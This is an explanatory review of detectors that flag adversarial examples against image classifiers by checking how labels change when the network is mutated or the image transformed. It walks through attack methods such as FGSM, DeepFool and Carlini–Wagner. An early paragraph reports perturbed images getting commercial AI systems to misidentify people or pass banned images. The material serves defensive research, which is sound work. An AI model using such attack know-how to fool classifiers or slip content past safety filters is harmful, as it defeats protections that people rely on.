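# Sensitivity to Decision-Boundary Changes as a Signal for Detecting Adversarial Examples

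## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, mislabels it. In the best-known demonstration, adding faint noise to a photograph of a panda makes a network label it a gibbon, though people still see a panda. Researchers have studied such inputs in neural networks for more than a decade. Some try to build classifiers that resist them, and others try to build detectors that catch them. One group of detectors alters the classifier slightly, or compares it with a second classifier as the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) does, and checks whether the input's label stays the same.

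Current systems are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran a basic attack against publicly available image models, then showed the altered images to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. They made hundreds of attempts to get the systems to misidentify people or let banned images through, with success rates from 22% to 100% depending on the system and the task. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that even the textbook problem of resisting small, strictly bounded changes is largely unsolved.

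### Scores, margin and decision boundary

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. The network's layers turn this list into one score for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) calls these raw scores logits, their common name. The softmax function then turns them into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities. For one test image in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), a network for handwritten digits assigned 0.99 to the digit 7 and almost nothing to the other nine.

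A toy case shows the geometry. Suppose each input consists of only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the classifier has two classes:

- cat score = 2x₁ + 3x₂
- dog score = 5 − x₁ − x₂

The input (2, 1) gets 7 for cat and 2 for dog, so its label is cat. Its margin, the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up, is 5. The softmax turns that into a probability of about 99.3% for cat. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two scores tie. Here it is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, with cats on one side and dogs on the other.

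Doubling both scores everywhere would double the margin to 10 without moving the line, so the margin alone does not measure distance to the boundary. The distance is the margin divided by how steeply the margin changes as the input moves. For the linear case, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives it as the margin divided by the length of the weight vector. The weights here are (3, 4), which have length 5, so the input (2, 1), whose margin is 5, lies at distance 5/5 = 1 from the line.

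Most experiments on boundary sensitivity use three collections of small images, each with ten classes: MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (colour pictures of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32) and SVHN (colour crops of house numbers from street photographs, also 32 by 32). An MNIST image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and a CIFAR-10 image is a point in 3,072. The decision boundary is a curved surface with many pieces, one for each pair of classes that can tie for the highest score. No exact formula gives the distance to it, because the scores change at different rates in different places. The nearest piece is not always the one for the runner-up class, since the piece for a lower-scoring class may be closer if that class's score rises faster.

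### What counts as adversarial, and how large a change is

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, state the usual definition. Take an input x with correct label y, and add a perturbation δ whose size is at most ε. If the classifier gives x + δ any label other than y, then x + δ is an adversarial example. Everything depends on how one measures size, and two measures dominate:

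- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square the change to each number, add the squares, take the root.
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, however many others change too.

A shift of (−0.6, −0.8) in the toy case has an L2 size of 1 and an L∞ size of 0.8. For CIFAR-10 a common limit is L∞ = 8/255, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. All 3,072 values in an image may then change at once, each by up to 8 of its 255 steps, so the L2 size can reach about 1.74. Carlini and Wagner note that no such norm matches human perception perfectly. The norms are convenient measures, but an image can be far from the original in L2 and still look the same.

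Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that small changes to the input can flip the label in convolutional networks, the standard type for images, when the weights are random. Under mild conditions, one step of gradient descent on the input is enough with probability at least 0.95. For a typical input of d numbers, the length of that step is only about 1/√d of the input's length, up to a constant that depends on the architecture. When d = 3,072, 1/√d is about 1/55. The theorem does not cover trained networks, but it suggests that bad training data cannot fully explain adversarial examples.

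A natural input is one that nobody has altered to mislead the classifier, whether or not the classifier labels it correctly. Usage varies in the literature. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2018) defines any input that the network mislabels as adversarial, including ordinary test images, and reserves "normal" for inputs that the network labels correctly. This difference affects comparisons of error rates, because flagging an unaltered input that the network mislabels counts as a correct detection under that paper's definition, but as a false alarm if adversarial inputs must be deliberately altered.

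### Five attacks and where they land

The experiments mainly use five attacks. In all five, the attacker can read the network's weights and compute gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower a score or a loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce).

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (**FGSM**), which moves every pixel up or down by the same amount ε, whichever raises the loss for the correct label. It takes one step, without locating the decision boundary.

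**BIM**, the basic iterative method, repeats that step many times at a small size and clips the result so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) chose enough steps for the image to reach this limit. For an ε of 16 brightness levels, they used 20 steps of one level each.

**DeepFool** approximates the network as linear around the current image, moves the image to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. It then increases the total change by 2% to make sure the image crosses the network's actual boundary.

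**JSMA**, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack of Papernot and colleagues, makes large changes to a small number of pixels. At each step, it changes the pair of pixels that most raises the score of a chosen wrong class while lowering the scores of the others. It stops when the classifier outputs the chosen class or the attack reaches a limit on the number of changed pixels. On MNIST, it produced the chosen label 97.1% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average.

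The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that stays positive until the chosen wrong class has the highest score. The penalty is then zero and, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out, the procedure only shrinks the distance to the original image.

FGSM and BIM use up a fixed perturbation budget, while DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. In practice JSMA is closer to the second pair because it stops at the first success, though changing the last two pixels may carry the input some way past the boundary. In the toy case, DeepFool would move the cat at (2, 1) straight towards the line by (−0.6, −0.8), plus 2%, to (1.388, 0.184). Dog then leads by 0.1 and the boundary is 0.02 away. FGSM with ε = 1 lowers both numbers by 1, to (1, 0), where dog leads by 2 and the boundary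 is 0.4 away, twenty times as far.

Real networks show the same contrast. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM set to the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of the images, and DeepFool's changes were about five times smaller. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got one network to mislabel 89.4% of the altered digits at an average confidence of 97.6%, which is far from a tie between classes. A fixed budget does not always overshoot the boundary. An image that started far from it may end up just across it or not cross it at all. Kurakin and colleagues warn that neither FGSM nor BIM guarantees a wrong label, so anyone building a test set has to decide what to do with altered images that the network still labels correctly.

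The Carlini–Wagner attack can also produce examples far from the boundary. Its parameter κ sets the margin by which the wrong class should lead. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their main attacks, which leaves the image close to the boundary. A larger κ produces a more confident mistake but requires a larger change to the image, as Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, which reports tests on medical scans. How close an adversarial example lies to the boundary therefore depends as much on the attack's settings as on which attack is used.

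### Correcting the label or only raising an alarm

A defender can aim to classify adversarial inputs correctly. The main method is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images as well as clean ones. Success is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still labels correctly under attack. For *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected 186 such networks from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The most robust one for CIFAR-10, under the L∞ limit of 8/255, labels 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. The best undefended network labels 99.5% of clean images correctly, so the robust network makes roughly six more errors per hundred clean images, and it still mislabels about a quarter of images under attack.

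Detecting an adversarial example requires less than classifying it correctly. A detector does not have to identify the panda in a picture labelled "gibbon"; it only has to flag the label as unreliable. The system can then reject the input or pass it on for a closer check, as Wang and colleagues propose. The classifier is unchanged, so it keeps its accuracy on natural inputs. However, the detector can raise false alarms, and rejected inputs get no answer. That may be tolerable for a photo service, but less so for a car that must read a road sign immediately.

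### How to score a detector

A detector typically gives each input a suspicion score and flags everything above a threshold. Suppose it scores four adversarial examples and five natural inputs as follows:

| Type of input | Suspicion scores |
|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Natural | 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags three of the four adversarial examples, a detection rate of 75%. It also flags one of the five natural inputs, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but lowers the detection rate to 50%. Both rates therefore depend on the threshold as well as the quality of the detector.

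The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids that choice. It equals the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random natural input. The table has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The adversarial scores 0.9 and 0.8 each exceed all five natural scores, 0.6 exceeds four and 0.3 exceeds three. The adversarial score is therefore higher in 17 pairs, which gives an AUC of 17/20 = 0.85. The AUC is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect detector.

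A detector with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, a detector that misses a quarter of attacks at a false positive rate of 20% will raise about 200 false alarms for each attack. The detection rate at a low false positive rate is therefore often a better measure of practical value than the AUC.

### Moving the boundary

All of this concerned a fixed classifier and a changing input. The detectors that use boundary sensitivity reverse the roles: the input stays put and the classifier changes. In the toy case, let the constant in the dog score drop from 5 to 4.8. The line shifts by 0.04, and the leads become:

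| Input | Cat score minus dog score, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, (2, 1) | +5.0 | +5.2 |
| DeepFool, (1.388, 0.184) | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| FGSM, (1, 0) | −2.0 | −1.8 |

Only the DeepFool point changes label, returning to the correct one, cat. Had the line shifted the other way, none of the three points would have changed label, so one altered classifier is not enough and detectors of this type may try many. Wang and colleagues tested many slightly altered copies of real networks and measured how often the copies disagreed with the original (the label change rate). They observed that adversarial examples change label more often than natural inputs do when the decision boundary moves a little, which is the central claim of this line of work. An adversarial example can also keep its wrong label, as the FGSM point did here.

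## What it means for an input to be sensitive to a change in the boundary

Besides the label change rate, researchers measure boundary sensitivity with a difference vector, which compares the scores of two classifiers class by class.

### Counting labels or comparing scores

Let f be the original network and F a set of mutants, which are copies of f with a few weights or neurons altered. Wang and colleagues define the label change rate of an input x as

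ς(x) = (number of mutants in F that give x a different label from f) / (number of mutants in F)

A mutant is kept only if its accuracy on test data is at least 90% of the original's, so that the boundary does not move too far. If 190 of 500 mutants classify an image differently from the original, the image's estimated rate is 0.38, with a standard error of about 0.02. The rate also depends on F, because mutants with more altered neurons differ from the original more often.

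The other measure comes from *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain* (2021), the paper that introduced SID. It compares the primal classifier, which is the one under protection, with a dual classifier trained on transformed inputs. If f_i(x) is the primal classifier's raw score for class i and g_i(x) is the dual classifier's, the difference vector is

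S(x) = {f_i(x) − g_i(x)}, with one entry for each class

For CIFAR-10 it has ten entries.

The label change rate records only whether each mutant changes the predicted class, not how much the scores change. A mutant that cuts an image's margin from 5 to 0.01 counts as no change, while one that moves the margin from 0.01 to −0.01 counts in full. The difference vector S(x) records the sizes of the changes, and it needs one extra pass through a network where the label change rate may need hundreds. But it does not show whether the label changed, because it does not contain the primal classifier's margin. If the primal classifier puts class a first and class b second with margin m, the dual classifier's lead of a over b is m − (S_a − S_b), so b overtakes a only if S_a − S_b is larger than m.

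In the cat-and-dog example, suppose the second classifier is the version with the dog constant lowered from 5 to 4.8. The difference vector is then (0, 0.2) for every input, including the natural one, the DeepFool one and the FGSM one, although only the DeepFool input changes label. A difference vector helps a detector only if it differs between natural and adversarial inputs. This is why SID's dual classifier is meant to differ from the primal one mainly where the primal boundary is highly curved. One well-designed change may be as useful as many random ones, but if an adversarial input falls where the two classifiers agree, there are no other mutants to detect it.

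Difference vectors are also harder to interpret. Adding 3 to all of the dual classifier's scores would change every entry of S(x) without changing any label or probability. A detector therefore has to learn from examples which patterns are suspicious, whereas a label change rate needs only a threshold. *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2025) uses an intermediate measure, a single score equal to the confidence that an auxiliary model assigns to the primary model's label. The auxiliary model has a different architecture or training method, and its confidence tends to be low on adversarial examples and high on normal ones.

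### The chance of a label change

A simple model predicts how often random changes to the weights will flip a label. Take a network with weights θ and two classes, and let m be its margin on some input. Now add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every weight. If the noise is small, the margin responds almost linearly:

new margin ≈ m + ∇_θ m · u

Here u is the list of noise values, and the gradient ∇_θ m lists how fast the margin changes with each weight. The added term is a sum of independent normal variables with mean zero, so it is itself normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖∇_θ m‖. The label changes if the new margin is negative, which gives

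P(label change) ≈ Φ(−m / (σ‖∇_θ m‖))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The denominator is the typical swing in the margin. With a swing of 1.5, the formula gives:

| Margin | Margin divided by swing | Chance of a label change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.67 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 37% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

An input's chance of changing label depends as much on its swing as on its margin. An input with a margin of 4 and a swing of 12 also has a 37% chance of changing label.

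To a first approximation, the ratio m/‖∇_θ m‖ is the distance in weight space from the network to the nearest network that puts this input exactly on the boundary. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) derives exact expressions for this smallest change in simple architectures. DeepFool approximates the corresponding distance when the pixels change instead of the weights.

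The formula depends only on the margin and the gradient, not on whether someone designed the input to fool the model. A blurred photograph with a margin of 0.5 and a swing of 1.5 changes label as often as an adversarial example with the same values. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Generated Image Detection* (2024) uses sensitivity to weight changes to tell natural images from AI-generated ones, a task that involves no attacker. Using this signal to detect attacks therefore relies on the assumption that adversarial examples have small margins or large swings more often than ordinary inputs do.

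Under this formula, if the swing were the same for every input, the label change rate would rank inputs exactly as the margin does, and a defender could compute the margin in a single pass instead of running hundreds of mutants. The mutants add information only if the swing varies between inputs or the network's response to the changes is far from linear.

Most image networks contain units that output zero until their input passes a threshold, and changing the weights can switch these units on or off. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) splits the effect of weight noise into the error that would arise if every unit stayed on or off as before, and the error from units that switch. The first-order formula leaves out the error from switching, as well as the combined effect of changing several layers at once.

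The mutations in the experiments also depart from the formula's assumption of small Gaussian noise. Wang and colleagues' "Gaussian fuzzing" replaces selected weights with random draws from a normal distribution that has the layer's mean and spread. Another mutation multiplies a neuron's weights by −1. The formula's result cannot exceed 50% for an input with a positive margin, yet Wang and colleagues measured an average rate of 62% for one group of adversarial digits. With ten classes, any of nine others can overtake the top-scoring class, and large mutations may also lower the margin on average. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding which inputs are fragile than for predicting their rates.

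### Changing the model and changing the image

One can also run the test by altering the image instead of the network. *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) defines κ(x) as the share of randomly altered copies of an image that the network labels differently from the original. The paperिन uses up to 500 images of each kind and 1,000 altered copies of each image. With the smallest alterations on MNIST, κ averaged 0.13% for correctly labelled digits and 10.41% for Carlini–Wagner examples. With alterations ten times as large, the averages were 6.31% and 27.07%, a much smaller ratio.

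For a two-class linear classifier with weights w, testing an input x with weight noise is almost the same as testing it with pixel noise. Noise of size σ on the weights changes w·x by σ‖x‖, and noise of size τ on the pixels changes it by τ‖w‖. Since ‖w‖ is the same for every input, pixel noise ranks inputs by their margin |w·x|, while weight noise ranks them by |w·x|/‖x‖. The rankings differ only when inputs differ in length ‖x‖. For example, doubling an image's brightness doubles both its margin and its length, which makes it less sensitive to pixel noise but no less sensitive to weight noise.

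An attack barely changes the input's L2 length. A uniform mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 27.7, and a perturbation within the usual limit of 8/255 can change that by at most 1.74, or about 6%. So in a linear classifier, the two tests would nearly always agree about whether an adversarial example is more fragile than its original.

Random pixel noise moves an image toward the boundary much less than an attack of the same length does, which is why natural images keep their predicted labels under noise. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance d, noise with standard deviation d on each pixel value pushes the image across only 16% of the time. In 3,072 dimensions, that noise is about 55 times as long as the shortest change that would cross the boundary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured 100 correctly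 classified CIFAR-10 images and found the boundary close to them in up to 50 perpendicular directions, and in directions between those. But they searched for the directions in which the boundary was closest, and random noise has only a small component in any of them.

In a deep network, part of the link between the two tests survives, because the first layer still multiplies weights by inputs. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) uses this to bound one gradient by the other. In a fully connected first layer with weight matrix W₁, the bound works as follows. Let δ be the gradient of the margin with respect to the layer's output. The gradient in the weights has length ‖δ‖‖x‖, and the gradient in the input has length at most ‖W₁‖‖δ‖. Therefore

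‖gradient in the input‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) × ‖gradient in the first-layer weights‖

The bound implies that a large gradient with respect to the input comes with a large gradient with respect to the weights, unless the factor in front is large. The reverse doesn't hold, because an input can be sensitive to weight changes but stable under pixel changes. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) points out that the factor varies so much that the two kinds of sensitivity can correlate positively in one experiment and negatively in another.

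*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) proves that for any weight change up to a given size, some change to the input can compensate for it, and that the reverse also holds. The size of the compensating change depends on the data and on how strongly the outputs respond to each kind of change. Two inputs can need very different pixel changes to compensate for the same weight change, so the theorem does not guarantee that both tests rank inputs in the same order.

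Adding noise to the values entering a network's layers matches adding noise to its weights more closely when the noise is proportional to each value and enters at every layer. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Regression* (2024) found that these two kinds of noise, each scaled in proportion to what it changed, produced similar distributions of outputs in an untrained network with one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons. A detector that adds noise only to the image does not meet this condition, because the later layers receive no noise of their own.

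Sensitivity to weight changes also depends on how the weights represent the classifier. In a network whose units pass positive values unchanged and block negative ones, one can multiply all of a unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The network's outputs stay the same, so the boundary and the sensitivity to pixels do too. But noise of a fixed size is now smaller relative to the incoming weights and larger relative to the outgoing ones. *Minimum sharpness* (Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi, 2021) notes that such rescaling can change sensitivity to weights without limit. Mutations that flip signs avoid the problem because they scale with the weights. Gaussian fuzzing largely avoids it when the rescaling applies to a whole layer, because the spread of its noise is based on that layer's weights.

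Whether an effect is visible can depend on where the noise is added. *APEX* (2026) compared networks trained on data with different shares of random labels, which should break up their decision regions. As the share rose, the amount of noise needed to change a prediction fell steadily for noise in the internal activations, but showed no consistent fall for noise in the pixels or weights.

Experiments on adversarial inputs also suggest that altering the input and altering the model test different things. On MNIST, when Wang, Sun and colleagues altered the images slightly, Carlini–Wagner examples changed label more often than FGSM or JSMA examples. When Wang and colleagues altered the model instead, Carlini–Wagner examples changed label least often of the five groups, at a rate of 12% against 38% to 51% for the others. The attacks were run separately for each paper, so different settings may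 explain part of the reversal.

### Detectors that transform the image

Much of the work on input-side sensitivity uses transformations that should not change what a picture shows, such as a small rotation. Feature squeezing, a well-known family of methods, removes detail by smoothing the image or reducing the number of colour levels, then compares the model's predictions before and after.

Tian, Yang and Cai (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Image Transformation*, combine nine shifts with five rotations to make 45 versions of each image. They run every version through the classifier and train a small detector network on the resulting 450 scores. The detector caught nearly 99% of Carlini–Wagner examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the attacker did not know about it. They explain that rotation and shifting can change the shape of the decision boundary. That makes sense if one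 treats "rotate, then classify" as a new classifier that receives the unaltered image. In that sense a fixed transformation also perturbs the boundary, so transforming the input and perturbing the boundary differ partly in how one describes them. SID's dual classifier goes further because it learns from transformed images, whereas Tian and colleagues reuse the original network.

*Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) needs only one transformation and no trained detector. The method compares the class probabilities p before a horizontal flip with the probabilities q after it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i), which is zero if the probabilities don't change. If they go from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.85, 0.15), the divergence is about 0.01, and if they go to (0.2, 0.8), it is about 1.15. Against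 Carlini–Wagner attacks by an attacker unaware of the detector, the flip gave an AUC of 0.936 and 0.976 on two CIFAR-10 networks and 0.966 on ImageNet. A 5% zoom did about as well.

A flip changes most of the pixels, so this test has little to do with distance to the boundary. It checks whether the classifier treats two views of the same object alike. Bahat and colleagues found no meaningful difference in how well it worked on CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without flipped images, although such training might be expected to make it fail. Predictions were also unstable on ordinary mistakes, but the flip score separated these from correct classifications less well, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.85.

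Using more transformations can lower error rates. In *Adversarial examples detection through the sensitivity in space mappings*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2020) train a detector on the combined results of 19 mappings of the image. They report a detection rate above 98% and a false positive rate below 1%, and the method takes less than 0.1 seconds per input, even on large images.

Another option is to compute the sensitivity directly. *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?* (Li, Wang and Wu, 2020) uses the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For two classes, this equals the length of the margin's gradient multiplied by 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin. That factor is 0.38 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.02 at a margin of 4, so inputs whose class scores are nearly tied stand out. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the measure clearly separated clean images from attacks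 that minimise the L2 size of the change, but not from L∞ attacks, which often land well past the boundary, so Li, Wang and Wu had to add a second detector that uses the pixels themselves.

*AEGIS* (2026) argues that most transformation-based detectors rely on a few measures of instability and do not account for what the scene means, which makes them less able to catch alterations that fit the scene.

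### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain models

How fragile an input is and how unusual it is are separate properties. A handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 may resemble many training images and still get nearly equal scores for the two classes. In the cat-and-dog example, the point (100, 100) may be nothing like the training data, but it has a margin of 695, and no small change to the classifier will alter its label. *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2020) accordingly divides detectors into those that test sensitivity to perturbation and those that measure distance from normal data. Detectors of the second kind estimate how densely normal examples fill the space around an input, or fit a distribution to each class, so they need enough examples of the predicted class. A detector based on label change rate needs normal examples only to set its threshold.

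Model uncertainty is more closely related to sensitivity. It is uncertainty about which weights are right given the training data, and it is often estimated by comparing the predictions of several networks that all fit the data. Mutants also form a set of networks, but they are selected only for reaching a minimum accuracy. To first order, if the weight noise has covariance matrix Σ, the swing is the square root of gᵀΣg, where g = ∇_θ m. Uniform noise has the same variance in every direction in weight space, while an uncertainty estimate would make Σ small in directions that the training data constrain and large elsewhere. The two methods can therefore disagree about the same input.

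Dropout, a popular estimate of uncertainty, runs an image through the network 30 to 50 times with random units switched off and measures how much the output varies. Because dropout changes the model, the formula suggests that its signal should weaken as the margin grows. Bahat and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10. As they increased the margin by raising the confidence setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack, the AUC of dropout fell to about 0.5 or below, while the flip score, which changes the image instead of the model, kept working.

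Wang and colleagues set their label change rate beside two alternatives. These are their AUCs on CIFAR-10, with mutants made by inverting neurons:

| Inputs to detect | Density and dropout uncertainty | Random changes to the image | Random changes to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| JSMA | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| FGSM aimed at a substitute network | not reported | 0.93 | 0.87 |
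| Natural inputs with a wrong label | not reported | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Changing the model worked better than changing the image on JSMA and Carlini–Wagner attacks, which stop soon after the label changes. It worked slightly worse on FGSM and clearly worse on FGSM examples made for another network. The comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues seem to have taken the alternatives' figures from earlier papers; they leave out DeepFool because nobody had reported figures for it. Still, the nine-point gap on Carlini–Wagner examples is hard to explain if image noise and model noise are the same test.

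## Random changes to the network and how often labels change

The main measurements of label change rates come from Wang and colleagues, who adapted mutation testing from software engineering. In mutation testing, programmers check a set of tests by planting small faults in copies of a program and counting how many of the faulty copies the tests catch. Wang and colleagues instead make altered copies of a neural network and use them to check an input.

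### Four ways to alter a network

Wang and colleagues used four kinds of mutation:

- Gaussian fuzzing redraws selected weights at random.
- Weight shuffling selects some neurons and puts each one's weights in a random order.
- Neuron switching exchanges the weights of neurons in the same layer.
- Neuron inversion multiplies a selected neuron's weights by −1, so a neuron that was active for an input tends to become inactive.

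None of these changes requires retraining. The mutation rate is the share of weights or neurons altered. On MNIST, Wang and colleagues used LeNet, which has 236 neurons, at rates of 1%, 3% and 5%, so neuron inversion altered 3, 8 or 12 neurons. On CIFAR-10, they used GoogLeNet, which has 7,914 neurons, at rates of 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.7%, or 24, 40 and 56 neurons.

The original networks labelled 98.3% of MNIST test images and 90.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A mutant had to keep at least 90% of that accuracy, which meant 88.5% on MNIST and 81.5% on CIFAR-10. This rule is loose, since a LeNet mutant on MNIST could make almost seven times as many mistakes as the original and still pass. Wang and colleagues collected 500 passing mutants for each setting and ran them on 1,000 correctly labelled natural images and up to 1,000 successful adversarial examples per attack.

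### How often the labels changed

These are the average label change rates on CIFAR-10 with inverted neurons:

| Inputs | 0.3% of neurons | 0.5% | 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, correctly labelled | 2.2% | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| FGSM aimed at a substitute network | 10.4% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| FGSM | 14.1% | 27.9% | 36.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 19.8% | 34.0% | 41.2% |
| JSMA | 28.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
| DeepFool | 30.8% | 47.7% | 54.4% |

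With 40 neurons inverted, DeepFool images changed label on nearly half of the mutated networks, compared with about one in twenty for natural images. Every group of adversarial examples had a higher average label change rate than the natural images, for all four kinds of mutation and at every mutation rate.

Adversarial inputs change label more often than natural ones, but the ratio between their rates shrinks as the mutation rate rises. DeepFool images changed label 14 times as often as natural ones at the lowest mutation rate, 9.4 times as often at the middle rate and 7.5 times as often at the highest. For MNIST digits altered with FGSM, the ratio fell from 37 to 14. Natural inputs almost never change label at the lowest mutation rate, so a small absolute increase multiplies their rate several times.

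A high ratio does not necessarily make detection easy. As the DeepFool ratio halved, the gap between the two averages widened from 29 to 47 percentage points. The highest ratio in the study, about 370, comes from dividing by a natural rate of only 0.12%, with a margin of error of 0.07 points. When Wang and colleagues switched 0.5% of GoogLeNet's neurons, DeepFool images changed label 43 times as often as natural ones, but the rates were only 0.86% and 0.02%. At that rate, a DeepFool image changes label on about four mutants in 500, so a detector would have to run hundreds of mutants to pick up the difference.

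Some of the averages also combine images that behave very differently. With 1% neuron switching on MNIST, FGSM digits had an average label-change rate of 44.7%, with a 99% margin of error of 3.9 points. For 1,000 images, this implies a standard deviation of about 48 points, close to the maximum possible. So nearly half of these digits must have changed label on almost every mutant, and the rest on almost none. Small random movements of the boundary should not produce this split, because they would change an image's label at most about half the time. The mutations may move these digits in the same direction nearly every time, or some saved images may have already lost their wrong label on the original network. DeepFool images on CIFAR-10 do not show this split. Their standard deviation at the middle mutation rate is about 15 points, so their average describes a typical image reasonably well.

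### Comparison with two other detectors

These are the AUCs on MNIST:

| Inputs to detect | Density and dropout uncertainty | Random changes to the image | Neuron inversion | Gaussian fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.906 | 0.977 | 0.974 | 0.975 |
| JSMA | 0.981 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.979 | 0.939 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| FGSM aimed at a substitute network | not reported | 0.940 | 0.979 | 0.976 |
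| DeepFool | not reported | not reported | 0.988 | 0.989 |

Model mutation does slightly worse on FGSM and about two points worse on Carlini–Wagner. On CIFAR-10 it also does worse in both FGSM comparisons. Across the two datasets, mutation does better in six of ten comparisons if the best of its four kinds is picked for each one, counting natural images with wrong labels as a group. But a defender has to choose one kind before the attack arrives. Neuron inversion alone does better in five of the ten, and Gaussian fuzzing alone does better in four.

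The comparison with density and dropout is rough on MNIST too. The density and dropout figures are identical to those Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) published in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, but they used different networks and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that limits how many pixels change. Wang and colleagues used the L2 version. Feinman and colleagues also counted images with random noise as inputs that a detector should let through.

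### Deciding when to stop

Running all 500 mutants on every input would waste time, because for many inputs the result is clear after fewer. Wang and colleagues therefore use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. They check the accumulated evidence after each mutant and stop once it is strong enough to judge the input adversarial or normal.

For CIFAR-10 with 0.5% of neurons inverted, the test works as follows:

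1. Set a threshold. Wang and colleagues take the upper end of the 99% confidence interval for the average rate of natural inputs, which is 5.05% + 0.91% = 5.96%.
2. Leave an indifference zone of a tenth of the threshold, about 0.6 points, on either side. This gives a lower rate p₁ = 5.36% and an upper rate p₀ = 6.56%.
3. Run the input through n mutants and count the label changes, z.
4. Compute R = [p₁^z (1 − p₁)^(n−z)] / [p₀^z (1 − p₀)^(n−z)]. This is how many times likelier the results would be if the input's true rate were 5.36% than if it were 6.56%.
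5. With both error bounds at 5%, flag the input if R falls to 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053, clear it if R reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, and otherwise run another mutant.

R starts at 1. Each label change multiplies it by 0.0536/0.0656, or about 0.82, and each agreeing mutant multiplies it by 0.9464/0.9344, or about 1.013. After fifteen label changes in a row, R falls to 0.049 and the test flags the input. If every mutant agrees with the original network, R reaches 19 after 233 mutants. One label change cancels about 16 agreements. The test should therefore flag a typical DeepFool image, whose label changes on 48% of mutants, after about 33 mutants, and an FGSM image whose label changes on 28% after about 63.

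The algorithm as printed is flawed because it recomputes R only after a label change, so it would never clear an input whose label none of the mutants change. The figure of 233 is based on a check after every mutant, as Wang and colleagues describe in their text.

### Accuracy and cost of the full detector

With these settings, the full detector gave the following results. The mutation rate was 5% on MNIST and 0.5% on CIFAR-10. The number of mutants is the average for adversarial inputs.

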